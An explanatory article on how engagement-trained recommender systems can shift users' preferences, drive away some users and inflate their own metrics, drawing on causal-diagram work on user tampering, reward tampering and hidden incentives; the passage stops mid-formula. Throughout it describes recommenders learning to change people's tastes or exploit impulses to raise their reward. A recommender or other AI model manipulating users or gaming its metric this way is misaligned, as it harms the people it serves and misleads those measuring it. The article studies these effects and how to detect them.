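# How recommender systems can manipulate users and the metrics they are optimised on, and how to detect it

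## How recommenders are trained and measured, and what counts as manipulation

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user of a service, such as the next video, the posts in a feed or the products on a shop's front page. Companies use recommenders because a catalogue may hold millions of items, and a user will look at only a few dozen. A recommender's policy is the rule it uses to pick items, given what the company has recorded about a user. Engineers mostly choose an objective, which is a number that training pushes up, and let a learning algorithm find a policy that scores well on it, rather than writing the policy by hand. On large platforms, the objective is usually based on engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits.

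A video service's average watch time can rise because its recommender finds better videos for people. It can also rise because people's tastes shift towards what the service has plenty of, because those who watched little stop using it, or because autoplay keeps running after the viewer has left the room. Researchers who study manipulation by recommenders ask how much of a rise in engagement these other causes explain, and whether a policy can learn to raise engagement in these ways without anyone at the company intending it.

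### One pass through a video feed

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide from an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, divides what happens when someone opens a video app into four stages: moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. Moderation removes videos that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then makes a fast, rough selection, because examining every video for every visit would take too much computation. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), by a ByteDance team, describes a shopping recommender in which this step picks thousands of candidates from a catalogue on the scale of a billion items. A simple scoring step then cuts the thousands to hundreds, and one that uses more computation sets the final order, all within a few hundred milliseconds.

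Ranking is where engagement enters. For each candidate a model predicts how likely this user is to like it, comment on it, share it or keep watching. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, reduces the prediction to one question: how did similar users respond to similar posts? A formula then combines the predictions into a single score. The philosopher Étienne Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified example:

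score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

Here P(like) is the predicted probability of a like, and likewise for the other terms. As an invented example, suppose a cooking lesson has a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a comment, 1% of a share and 2% of being clickbait, while for a clip of two people shouting at each other the chances are 5%, 8%, 4% and 5%. If each has an expected viewing time of half a minute and no other penalties, the lesson scores 2.03 and the clip 2.19. The clip ranks higher, despite being half as likely to get a like, because the chosen weights count a comment as three likes and a share as ten. X (2026), in the notes to its published ranking code, also lists negative weights for the predicted chance that a user will block, mute or report an author.

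Re-ranking adjusts the order for other reasons, such as keeping one creator from filling the screen. The app then shows the feed and logs what it showed and what the user did. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half the videos, leaves records on more than half a million videos. These records contain no responses to videos the app never showed, and the responses they do contain reflect placement as well as taste, because people pay more attention to whatever is at the top.

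Finally, engineers retrain the model on the new logs. The training algorithm compares each prediction with the recorded response and adjusts the model to reduce the error. The updated model chooses tomorrow's videos, and the responses to those become the next training data. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, describe this feedback loop as two coupled systems, in which the recommender's output affects the user's internal state and the user's behaviour affects the recommender's state. They object that standard designs treat a user's tastes as a fixed quantity to estimate, even though the recommendations may be changing those tastes.

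Companies are now merging the stages. *OneTrans-V2* runs all the selection and scoring steps in one neural network, and ByteDance measured a 9.74% rise in the value of goods sold after deploying it. Operators can also shift the network towards a different business goal by changing a setting while it runs, without retraining, so the training objective no longer fully determines what the system optimises for. Tencent's *TGR* (2026) describes an industry-wide move towards models that generate the whole list at once. These newer systems still follow the cycle of predicting, showing, logging and retraining.

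### Horizons, tests and holdouts

An objective has a time horizon as well as a set of weights. The user's current response earns a score r₁, the next response earns r₂, and so on. A myopic recommender picks the item with the highest expected r₁. A long-horizon recommender picks the item that leads to the highest expected total, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, often giving later terms less weight.

The usual way to optimise a recommender for long-term results is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, records the rewards that follow, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more total reward. The algorithm can therefore credit a recommendation for something the user does many sessions later.

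A toy model from Dean and colleagues shows how an objective's time horizon changes which effects it measures. A user's watch time equals the quality of the current video multiplied by the user's attention span. After each video, the attention span halves and then increases by that video's quality. With quality held at 1, attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If the service cuts quality to 0.5, watch time drops at once to 1, then to 0.75, and keeps falling towards 0.5. A myopic objective includes only the first drop, while a long-horizon objective also includes the later decline caused by the user's shrinking attention span. Attention span is a benign example, but the same arithmetic would apply if videos built up a habit or a grievance.

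The metric doesn't distinguish between them either. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that standard engagement metrics assign no value, positive or negative, to a change in preferences. A system that completely changed a user's tastes would still score well as long as the user stayed engaged.

Before releasing a new version to everyone, companies usually run an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare the averages. Tencent, for example, reports gains of up to 1.22% in average watch time from one of the models in *TGR*. Random assignment makes it credible that the new version caused the gain, but it doesn't show whether people watched more because the videos suited them better or because they themselves had changed.

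Short tests can also be misleading about long-term effects. Moehring and colleagues write that a platform may run thousands or tens of thousands of experiments a year, many lasting days or weeks. A change that makes people more satisfied over a year can look like a failure in its first month, when daily minutes fall, and the reverse can also happen. Some companies therefore keep a holdout, a group of users who stay on the older design for months or years. If engineers stop retraining the models that serve this group, its recommendations get worse, which makes the newer design look better by comparison.

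In a post-period test, the company gives both groups the same system after the experiment ends, so any remaining difference in behaviour must come from the users, not the system. In an audit, outsiders who cannot assign users to groups compare what a live feed shows with a baseline, such as the same posts in chronological order.

### Four proposed conditions for manipulation

Manipulation here means manipulation of users by the recommender. The field also uses the word for attacks on a recommender by outsiders with fake accounts or ratings, which are a separate problem. Philosophers disagree about what separates manipulation from persuasion even between two people, and the question is harder with machines because it is possible that nobody intended the influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing proposals by incentive, intent,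 covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour would increase its reward in training. The incentive comes from the training set-up, so it exists even if the system never learns the behaviour. The system may not learn it because there is too little data, the model is too small, or training settles on another strategy.

Intent is the proposed remedy for that gap, and Carroll and colleagues define it without requiring the system to have a mind. A system has intent if its behaviour can be understood as the product of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. One possible test, which they take from work on recognising agents, is to change how actions influence the world and see whether the policy adapts. In a feed, a policy that finds a new way to make users irritable whenever the old one stops working has the functional equivalent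 of intent, while a policy that showed irritating videos during a burst of random exploration does not. Researchers have no agreed way to run such a test on a deployed system, and they can barely start without access to the model.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But it is unclear what a person has to be unaware of. Nearly everyone knows that a feed is chosen for them, but almost nobody knows the weights, so nearly every feed is covert if not knowing the weights is enough, and hardly any is if people must be unaware of the selection itself. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a paper on legal definitions from the same year, treats covertness as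 a good proxy for manipulation that can still be counterproductive in particular cases.

To judge whether a recommender harmed someone, we have to ask whether that person would have been better off if the system had acted differently. The answer depends on the alternative, which could be a chronological feed, a random feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. Comparing users with their earlier selves does not solve the problem, because people change anyway, often for the better. Some researchers avoid the question by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would include a program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more, since the program is designed to change what pupils believe and would be useless if it did not.

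Brown bases his standard on people's own desires. Drawing on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, he separates first-order desires, the things people spontaneously want, from second-order desires, the wants they endorse on reflection. A smoker who wishes not to want cigarettes has a conflict between the two. On this view, an influence is wrong when it moves people against what they would endorse. Brown argues that current feeds tend to do this by design, because behaviour is a poor guide to endorsement. If he pauses on a video for twelve seconds, for example, the log is the same whether he enjoys such videos, it merely caught his eye, he thinks it a waste of time, he hates it, or his spouse was talking to him.

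### Jazz, anger and one in the morning

In the first example, a rock listener's feed includes a jazz recording. She lets it play, the recommender adds more jazz, and within a year she is buying tickets to jazz concerts. If listeners with broad tastes stay subscribed for longer, the recommender may have had an incentive to shift her preferences, and a long-horizon policy may even have learned to broaden tastes for that reason. She knew none of this. Three of the four conditions could hold, but it would still be odd to call her a victim, because she has lost nothing and is glad of the change.

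Brown adds that feeds can help people understand themselves, which is another reason to resist the charge. He cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify recommended more and more stories and music on that theme. But he worries that, because recommenders are opaque, people may read a truth about themselves into a recommendation that was based on their postcode.

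Anger is harder to judge. A man's feed contains more and more political clips that infuriate him, and he comments and shares far more than he used to. With weights like those in the formula above, even a myopic policy has an incentive to anger him, because anger produces comments immediately. Carroll and colleagues consider it plausible that such one-step incentives contribute to the spread of angry content and clickbait, but they add that supply, demand and the structure of social networks could produce much the same pattern.

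The man may already have been angry, and the policy gave him what he responds to (sorting), or the policy may have made him angrier than he would otherwise have been (change). His activity log would look similar in both cases, and this ambiguity recurs throughout the subject. Whether he was harmed is also open to dispute, since some things deserve anger. The case for manipulation is strongest if he has become angrier in general, would not endorse that change on reflection, and has a feed whose policy selects for it.

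In the last case, the user's preferences do not change. A woman who means to be asleep by midnight is still watching short clips at one in the morning. Her tastes are the same as they were earlier in the week, so any measure of preference shift would be zero. The time of day is an ordinary input to a recommender, and a myopic model can learn that she watches longer late at night without optimising for her future behaviour. The influence is not well hidden either, since she knows she is still awake. If anything is wrong, it is that the feed appeals to an impulse she would disown.

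Such conflicts are common. Brown cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their own screen time without being offered a reward. They were still using the limits in the final weeks, and their screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. But we cannot tell from the log which late-night viewers have such a conflict, because a nurse relaxing after a shift would leave the same trace.

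The cases show that the four conditions can occur separately. The jazz listener's preferences changed without harm. The late-night viewer came to some harm although her preferences stayed the same, so exploitation is perhaps the better word for what happened to her. A definition based only on preference shift would count the first case as manipulation and miss the second. It is ultimately up to the people affected to judge whether an influence was harmful or unwelcome, but asking them is an imperfect method because someone whose values have changed may approve of the change afterwards. Experiments can address whether the influence occurred and why the policy exerts it.

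### Three claims and three targets

People who say that a recommender manipulates its users usually mean that it changed the users, that the change raised its objective, and that its policy learned to cause the change because doing so raised the objective. These are three separate factual claims, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for the next.

To show that a recommender changed its users, a researcher has to compare them with what they would have become without it. The jazz listener might have come to like jazz anyway, for example after meeting a saxophonist. The researcher also has to measure separately whether the change raised the objective, because some changes reduce engagement. If the app gave her a taste for jazz and she now spends her evenings in clubs, she spends fewer hours listening on the app.

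The claim about learning is the hardest to establish. A policy trained only on immediate clicks may happen to narrow someone's interests, and people with narrow interests may click more, although training never credited the early recommendations with the later clicks. In that case, the extra clicks would not explain why the policy narrows interests. A good test would be to change the training so that later clicks no longer count, and check whether the narrowing stops. But Carroll and colleagues note that repeated retraining and tuning can favour long-term strategies even when each model is myopic. If engineers keep whichever version retains more users, they select for long-term effects that the training did not reward. When all three claims hold for a change in preferences or opinions, researchers call it user tampering, a term with a formal definition in causal models. Meeting these conditions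 does not establish harm, since the mathematics program could meet them all.

A recommender can raise its score by changing who its users are, as well as what they prefer, because people decide whether to stay partly based on what they see. Suppose a service has 100 users, half of whom watch for 60 minutes a day and half for 20, for an average of 40. If a change to the feed drives away 25 of the light viewers, the average rises to almost 47 minutes, even though nobody's preferences have changed and total watch time has fallen by an eighth.

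The last target of manipulation is the measurement itself. Engagement is a proxy for something else, such as value to the user or future revenue, and a policy can raise engagement without raising either. Until 2012 YouTube optimised for the rate at which people clicked on videos, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, and misleading thumbnails flourished because a click counted the same even if the video disappointed the viewer. The late-night viewer is another example, since the log records her extra hour as if she had valued it.

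One feed can act on all three targets at once. A feed full of angry political posts may make some users angrier, drive calmer ones away, and collect thousands of irritated replies that the formula scores the same as friendly ones. Each effect would raise the average number of replies per user, so that average alone could not show which had occurred.

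## Causal models of why changing the user can pay

Suppose a news app can show a user either sober news or outrage items, and its recommender scores one point per click. At first she clicks sober news with probability 0.30 and outrage items with probability 0.25. A single outrage item permanently raises her probability of clicking later ones to 0.45 and has no other effect on her. These numbers are made up to illustrate when changing a user raises the recommender's total score.

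A myopic policy shows sober news every time because 0.30 is higher than 0.25. A policy that also counts later clicks selects outrage when there are at least two recommendations to make.

| Number of recommendations | Expected clicks, sober news only | Expected clicks, outrage only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 4.30 |

Over ten recommendations, the first outrage item gets 0.25 expected clicks and each of the other nine gets 0.45, for a total of 4.30. Compared with sober news, the first outrage item gets 0.05 fewer clicks and each later one gets 0.15 more.

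Often there is no fixed last recommendation. Reinforcement learning then uses a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ to the power k. With an endless horizon the two totals are:

sober news: 0.30 + 0.30γ + 0.30γ² + … = 0.30 / (1 − γ)

outrage: 0.25 + 0.45γ + 0.45γ² + … = 0.25 + 0.45γ / (1 − γ)

Outrage is the better choice when the second total exceeds the first. Multiplying both by (1 − γ) turns that condition into 0.25(1 − γ) + 0.45γ > 0.30, which simplifies to 0.20γ > 0.05, so γ must be above 0.25. Reinforcement learning commonly uses discount factors above 0.9, well over this threshold.

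In general, if the first item loses c expected clicks and each later one gains g, changing the user increases the discounted total when γ > c / (c + g). If the click rate on outrage rose only to 0.31, the gain would be 0.01 and the threshold would be 0.83. If it rose only to 0.29, changing the user would not increase the total over any horizon, because the changed user would still prefer sober news.

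Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general result for a person who can have either of two sets of preferences, where the system can trigger an irreversible change from one to the other. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, influencing the person is optimal for any sufficiently long horizon. The news app meets this condition because its best long-run average reward is 0.45 after the change and 0.30 without it.

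One of their examples shows why this is troubling. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so the first one scores −100. But it also turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores +100, so influencing him produces a net gain from the third step onwards. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning adds up his reactions, each scored by his preferences at the time. Bob's later approval therefore counts in full, even though he originally wanted to see no conspiracy theories.

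Lengthening the horizon can also remove the incentive to show clickbait, which gets immediate clicks but makes users distrust later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but they conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence users.

### The user as a hidden variable

The app example assumes that we know how the user changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out a more general model, which leaves open what the effect of a recommendation is and records only that there may be one. They begin with a Markov decision process, the standard way to describe a problem for reinforcement learning. It has five parts:

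- The state S is what the recommender knows, such as how often the user clicked on each topic in the last hour, six hours and day.
- The action A is the item or set of items it recommends.
- The transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action.
- The reward function R turns recorded behaviour into a number, such as one point per click.
- The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count.

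They then draw the process as a causal influence diagram, in which a square stands for a decision, a diamond for a reward and a circle for anything else that varies. A solid arrow means that the first node may affect the second. A dashed arrow into a square shows what the decision-maker knows when it chooses. In the simplest version, the recommendation A₁ affects the next state S₂, which includes whether the user clicked, and S₂ determines the reward R₁.

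Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this version leaves out the user. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both, so it has to treat them alike. But Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics, because her clicks also depend on her interests, which the recorded state leaves out.

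They call this hidden variable θᵀ, where the T indicates that it affects transitions. It stands for whatever interests and opinions the record fails to capture, and it adds two arrows to the diagram at each step. One runs from the user's present interests to the next state, because interests affect clicks. The other runs from the recommendation to the user's later interests, because what people read may change them. Together these arrows create a new route from action to reward:

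A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₂

In the news app, A₁ is the first outrage item, θ₂ is the user's new readiness to click on outrage, S₃ records her response to the second item, and R₂ is the point for that click. The designers want the recommender to earn rewards only through the state, by showing people things they already like, but it can also earn them through θ₂, by changing what people like. Rewarding something else, such as time spent on an article, complicates the diagram but doesn't remove the route through θ₂.

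### What the diagram can and cannot establish

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the rules for interpreting such a diagram. It defines an instrumental control incentive, which exists on a variable when a system's influence over that variable affects the system's expected score. To test for one, we hold the decision fixed, give the variable the value it would have had under a different decision, and see whether the expected score changes. In symbols, there is an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, the expected values of U and U(X_d) differ, where U is the total score and X_d is the value X would take under some other decision d.

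With two recommendations, the news app's best plan is to show outrage twice, which gets 0.70 expected clicks. If it still showed outrage twice but the user's tastes developed as if the first item had been sober news, her chance of clicking the second item would stay at 0.25 and the total would fall to 0.50. The difference of 0.20 comes from changing her tastes, so there is an instrumental control incentive on them.

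Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to a reward. We can therefore check whether the incentive is possible without knowing any probabilities, but the path doesn't show that the incentive exists. The app has the same diagram whether outrage clicks rise to 0.29 or 0.45, yet at 0.29 the best policy never shows outrage. For this reason, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) write in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent but never that one is present. By an instrumental goal, they mean an event that the system can cause and that would increase its reward.

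The method has two other limits. It cannot compare the strengths of incentives, so it cannot show whether a recommender gains more from changing users than from matching them better. It also does not account for side effects. If a recommender made every user angrier but gained nothing from their anger, the diagram would correctly show no incentive. Removing an incentive to change users therefore does not necessarily prevent the change. This matters for path-specific objectives, the training method that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*.

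### Learnable and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans use these ideas to define user tampering in two ways. Under the first definition, user tampering is learnable for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the hidden user variable at some point. The recommender has such a goal when the diagram contains a path from action through user to reward and some achievable change in the user would raise the expected reward.

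A recommender may never find such a strategy, so the second definition concerns what it has learned. A recommender exploits user tampering if and only if, in at least one state, its policy recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations could not affect users' later preferences.

The comparison with an imaginary policy is necessary because neither the feed nor the user's behaviour shows why a policy chose an item. Suppose the news app's user had started with a 0.35 chance of clicking on outrage. A myopic policy would now show her outrage, and that chance would rise to 0.45. From outside, this would look just like tampering. But a recommender trained where outrage had no lasting effect would have made the same choice, since 0.35 is more than the 0.30 chance of a click on sober news, so the change in the user does not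 explain the policy. It does explain the policy in the original example, because without the lasting effect outrage would stay at 0.25 and even the most patient policy would choose sober news.

But read literally, the second definition is too broad. The myopic policy from the original example might show one outrage item by accident, perhaps while exploring at random. The user's chance of clicking on outrage is now 0.45, so the policy continues with outrage. In the imaginary world her chance would still be 0.25, and the policy would return to sober news. The two policies differ in that state, so the myopic one counts as exploiting tampering, even though its objective never included later clicks and it had no instrumental goal to change her. This conflicts with Kasirzadeh and Evans's own view that tampering must be learnable before a policy can exploit it.

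A narrower test would compare only the recommendations made to users whom the recommender has not yet influenced. The myopic policy passes because it shows these users sober news in both worlds. The long-horizon policy fails because it shows them outrage only in the world where outrage changes people. Even failing this narrower test does not show that a policy is harmful. A policy that withholds clickbait to preserve users' trust would also fail, because it would show clickbait freely if users could not lose trust.

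### Why remedies for reward tampering do not carry over

A user's response determines whether a recommendation earns any reward, so the user can be treated as part of the recommender's reward function. Everitt and colleagues do this in their work on reward tampering. They write that if social media algorithms influence people's emotions to get more likes, as some suspect, then current systems already tamper with their reward process. Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree with this classification, which has practical consequences.

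Tampering with a reward function means changing the rule that turns events into points. A recommender would do this if it altered the app's code so that scrolling past an item counted as ten clicks. In the outrage example, the rule stays the same and each click is worth one point, but the recommender changes how often the user clicks. In a Markov decision process, the transition function determines how often clicks happen, so Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering a form of transition tampering.

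Most of the remedies that Everitt and colleagues analyse protect the reward function. One is for a system to evaluate its future with its present reward function, while planning for later versions of itself that may have a different one. Another is to treat what users say and do as evidence about a fixed goal that the designers intended. A third is to use the reward function that would have resulted if the system had followed a safe, fixed policy. All three assume that the hidden quantity, here the intended goal, has no effect on how states change.

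In a recommender, the hidden quantity is the user's interests, which affect every click and therefore every new state. Designers could break that link only by removing all traces of users' responses from the state, but then the recommender could not learn which recommendations work. Judging the future by today's reward function does not help here, because that function gives one point per click and a user with a new taste for outrage clicks more.

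A fourth remedy could in principle carry over. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt and colleagues) suggests that designers build a model of what a user likes, then reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of actual clicks. For the news app, a model of the original user would predict a 0.25 chance of a click on each outrage item. Ten of them would earn 2.5 points, compared with 3.0 for sober news, so the recommender would no longer have an incentive to change her.

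The difficulty is that people also change for their own reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics independently. A recommender tied to an old model would go on showing her very little political content. To update the model safely, designers would need to separate changes the recommender caused from those that would have happened anyway, which is hard.

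Another problem is that companies usually fit click models to past user data, which already contain the effects of past recommendations, as *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out. Suppose half of the outrage items in the news app's logs went to people who had seen one before. Their average click rate would be 0.35, halfway between 0.25 and 0.45. A model using this average would rate outrage above sober news for everyone, including users who have never seen any outrage items. Everitt and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and recommended predicting how many clicks each post would get if the app offered it on its own.

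*Discovering Agents* draws a wider conclusion and names the work of Kasirzadeh and Evans among the applications it puts in doubt. The ordinary diagram looks the same whether the click model comes from contaminated logs or a clean experiment, but the recommender's choices depend on how users react to influence only when the model comes from the logs. The paper treats this dependence as a sign that the recommender is influencing people in a goal-directed way. That seems too strong for the logs example, since the predicted score for an individual user doesn't rise when she changes. But the criticism of the diagrams holds. To rule out an incentive, we need to know how engineers built the reward as well as which variables it depends on.

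### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

An incentive that a diagram allows may have no effect on what a recommender does. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between present, revealed and pursued incentives. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data, for example by altering users' interests or driving some users away. A present incentive is an incentive in the sense used so far. It is revealed to a particular learner if that learner, with enough capacity and training, would acquire the incentivised behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way.

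Ordinary machine learning has a familiar example of an incentive that is present but hidden. A model would do better on its final test if it had memorised the answers, but researchers keep the test data out of training, so training does not reward memorising them. In the news app, the incentive to show outrage is present because outrage produces more clicks in the long run. It is hidden from a learner with a discount factor of zero, which gets no credit for later clicks. A learner with a discount factor of 0.9 gets that credit, but it may still keep showing sober news if it has seen too few users to learn the effect.

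Krueger and colleagues give two reasons, besides limited data, limited capacity and chance, why a learner may not pursue a revealed incentive. The behaviour may be too hard to learn, for example if the recommender had to predict which items would drive particular users away. Or a stronger incentive, such as the one to predict clicks more accurately, may outweigh the revealed one. A recommender's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it has no incentive to misbehave, because a larger model or a longer training run might change that behaviour.

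Hiding an incentive can also fail when engineers select among myopic models by results that include the effects of earlier recommendations. Population-based training repeatedly replaces the weakest of many copies of a model with altered copies of the strongest. In simulations by Krueger and colleagues, it made users' interests shift faster and further.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the word "learnable", which suggests a revealed incentive, but their first definition requires only that influence is possible and would raise the reward, which is closer to an incentive that is present. Whether a particular algorithm would find the strategy with a realistic amount of data is a separate question, and the main objection concerns that question.

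### Russell's argument and the difficulty of learning to influence

The computer scientist Stuart Russell popularised the general idea in *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book about controlling AI. He argued that the best way to maximise clicks is to change people's preferences so that they become more predictable, rather than to find what they already like. He said that people with more extreme political views are easier to predict, so an algorithm that maximises clicks learns to move users towards the extremes. He presented this as already happening, with consequences that included a resurgence of fascism.

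A more predictable user doesn't necessarily click more, since a person who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable. But making someone more predictable can raise clicks when the recommender is uncertain about what they want. Suppose a man wants politics on half of all days and sport on the rest, and clicks with probability 0.6 when the app guesses correctly and never otherwise. The app can't tell the days apart, so it averages 0.3 clicks per recommendation. If he comes to want politics every day, the average doubles to 0.6, even though he is no keener on politics than he used to be on the days he wanted it. If the system were scored on the accuracy of its predictions instead, turning him into someone who never clicks would work just as well, because he would still be predictable.

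*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a blog post written in reply to Russell, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way but doubts that existing ones did. The post argues that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain would be lost in noise, and would be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already want. It also separates preferences from information. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel will click on its later videos, but may want the same things as before. Kasirzadeh and Evans don't make this distinction in their hidden variable, since they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably.

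The worked example is unrealistically favourable to tampering in both respects. A real app offers far more than two kinds of item, and a recommender gains less from changing a user it already serves well. If this user also clicks on cooking videos with probability 0.50, for example, raising her probability of clicking on outrage to 0.45 gains nothing.

The user in the example also changes very quickly. Suppose instead that each outrage item adds only 0.002 to her probability of clicking on the next, so that it takes a hundred items to get from 0.25 to 0.45. Outrage then needs 51 recommendations to match the total expected clicks from sober news. With an endless horizon, the discount factor has to exceed about 0.96, instead of 0.25, for outrage to be the better choice. A policy with a factor of 0.9 would recommend sober news even with a perfect model of the user, because a click fifty steps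 away would count for about half a per cent as much as a click now.

Noise makes the effect harder to detect. Suppose an experimenter observes one later recommendation per person and wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level. Each of two groups would need about 85 people for the original jump of 0.20, and about 740,000 for an increase of 0.002. The largest platforms have that many users, but a recommender has to learn such effects for many kinds of people and items at once, while other influences on the same people also vary.

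The objection is therefore strong against a learner that has to trace later clicks back to single recommendations. It is much weaker against A/B tests and population-based training, which compare whole policies and don't need to identify which item changed a user. Over a hundred recommendations, the slow version of outrage gets 34.9 clicks, compared with 30 for sober news. If users were otherwise identical, about 15 people in each group would be enough to detect that difference. Real users differ enormously, so a real test would need far more people, but the small effects would still have had time to add up.

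Simulation has answered only part of the objection. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender learned to polarise users, but it chose from just three kinds of content and used an algorithm that provably converges on the best policy. Large commercial systems have no such guarantee. The objection also does not apply to the immediate incentive to show people material that angers them, and following that incentive could still make them more extreme as a side effect.

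## Models of drift, selection and inflated metrics without foresight

A recommender that optimises only for the next click can still change its users, and it can raise its score without serving anyone better. Interests can reinforce themselves, badly served users can leave, people can act on impulses they would not endorse, and the score can count things that have no value to anyone. None of this requires the recommender to choose items for their effect on later behaviour, so it can happen even if those effects are too small and noisy to learn.

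### Interests that feed on themselves

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, give the simplest version. A person's opinion on some topic is a number x between 0 and 1, and each item has a stance r on the same scale. After every item, the opinion moves part of the way towards the item's stance:

new x = (1 − α)x + αr

The recommender chooses every item for the immediate response. It shows items with r = 1 to anyone above 0.5 and items with r = 0 to everyone else, on the assumption that people engage with what they agree with. If α is 0.1, two people who start at 0.51 and 0.49 reach 0.83 and 0.17 after ten items, then continue towards 1 and 0.

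The engagement formula that De Pasquale and colleagues use doesn't quite fit this rule, though. It multiplies x by r, so a person at 0.4 has an engagement of 0.4 with an item at 1 and 0 with an item at 0. A policy that maximised this number would show everybody items at 1 and move them all to the same extreme. Whether a myopic policy separates people or brings them together therefore depends on what they engage with, and De Pasquale and colleagues add that people sometimes engage with things that enrage them.

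In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind asked more generally when interests run to extremes. In their simulations, a person's interest in an item can be any number, positive or negative, and the chance of a click rises with it along an S-shaped curve. A click raises the interest by a small step, and seeing the item without clicking lowers it by the same step. At an interest of 0, the person clicks half the time, so her interest stays the same on average. At 1, she clicks 73% of the time, and with a step of 0.01 her interest rises by an average of about 0.005 per showing. At −1, it falls by the same amount. Interest therefore tends to drift away from 0, and a few chance clicks can decide the direction.

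Jiang and colleagues prove that a user's interest in an item the recommender shows repeatedly will at some point wander arbitrarily far from its start if there is a level above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Interest will go to one extreme and stay there if, in addition, each change in interest has a maximum size and the average change at extreme levels moves it further towards that extreme by at least a fixed amount.

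The condition for wandering is very easy to meet, because a long enough run of luck would eventually carry a person's interest in a topic past any limit, even if every click made her slightly tired of it. Only the stricter condition describes a real runaway, and some items in the paper's simulations don't meet it. Each item's step was drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01, and when the step is negative, clicks wear interest down, which pulls it back towards zero. The paper nevertheless states that interest in every item goes to an extreme.

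The simulations compared five recommenders, each showing five items at a time from a catalogue of 100. Foresight sped up the drift in interests but wasn't necessary for it. Interests moved fastest under a recommender that knew which items reinforced themselves most quickly and showed only those, which is also the best policy for total clicks in the long run. A purely myopic recommender that knew the person's current interests exactly and showed her five favourites produced the second-fastest drift. Two standard learning algorithms that mix favourites with exploration were slower, and random recommendations were slowest.

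Random recommendations did not stop the drift either, because every item was still shown repeatedly, just less often. When Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to the myopic recommender's choices, interests drifted faster, because the random choices uncovered items whose appeal grew more quickly than that of the original favourites. More noise slowed the drift again. The most reliable remedy was to combine exploration with a growing catalogue, so that no single item came up too often. Even this failed with the myopic recommender, because it went back to its favourites.

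Randomness works better in the model of De Pasquale and colleagues. If one item in five has a random stance, the opinions of people on the upper side average about 0.9 instead of approaching 1, though engagement falls somewhat. De Pasquale and colleagues assume that an unwelcome item pulls a person towards its stance, whereas in the runaway case of Jiang and colleagues, seeing something she dislikes makes her dislike it more. Anyone who proposes random recommendations as a remedy needs to know which assumption better fits the content in question.

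### Drift in a recommender that generalises

Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated, so a click on one football clip doesn't affect the recommender's predictions for other football clips. Real recommenders generalise across items, and one classic method is matrix factorisation. The recommender describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. It multiplies the user's list by the item's list, entry by entry, and adds the products to get a score s. An S-shaped curve turns s into a predicted chance that the user will like the item. After each response, training adjusts the user's list to reduce the prediction error.

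Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, add one assumption about people. Users like items with positive scores slightly more than the recommender predicts, and items with negative scores slightly less. The gap is

true chance − predicted chance = γ × a × 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

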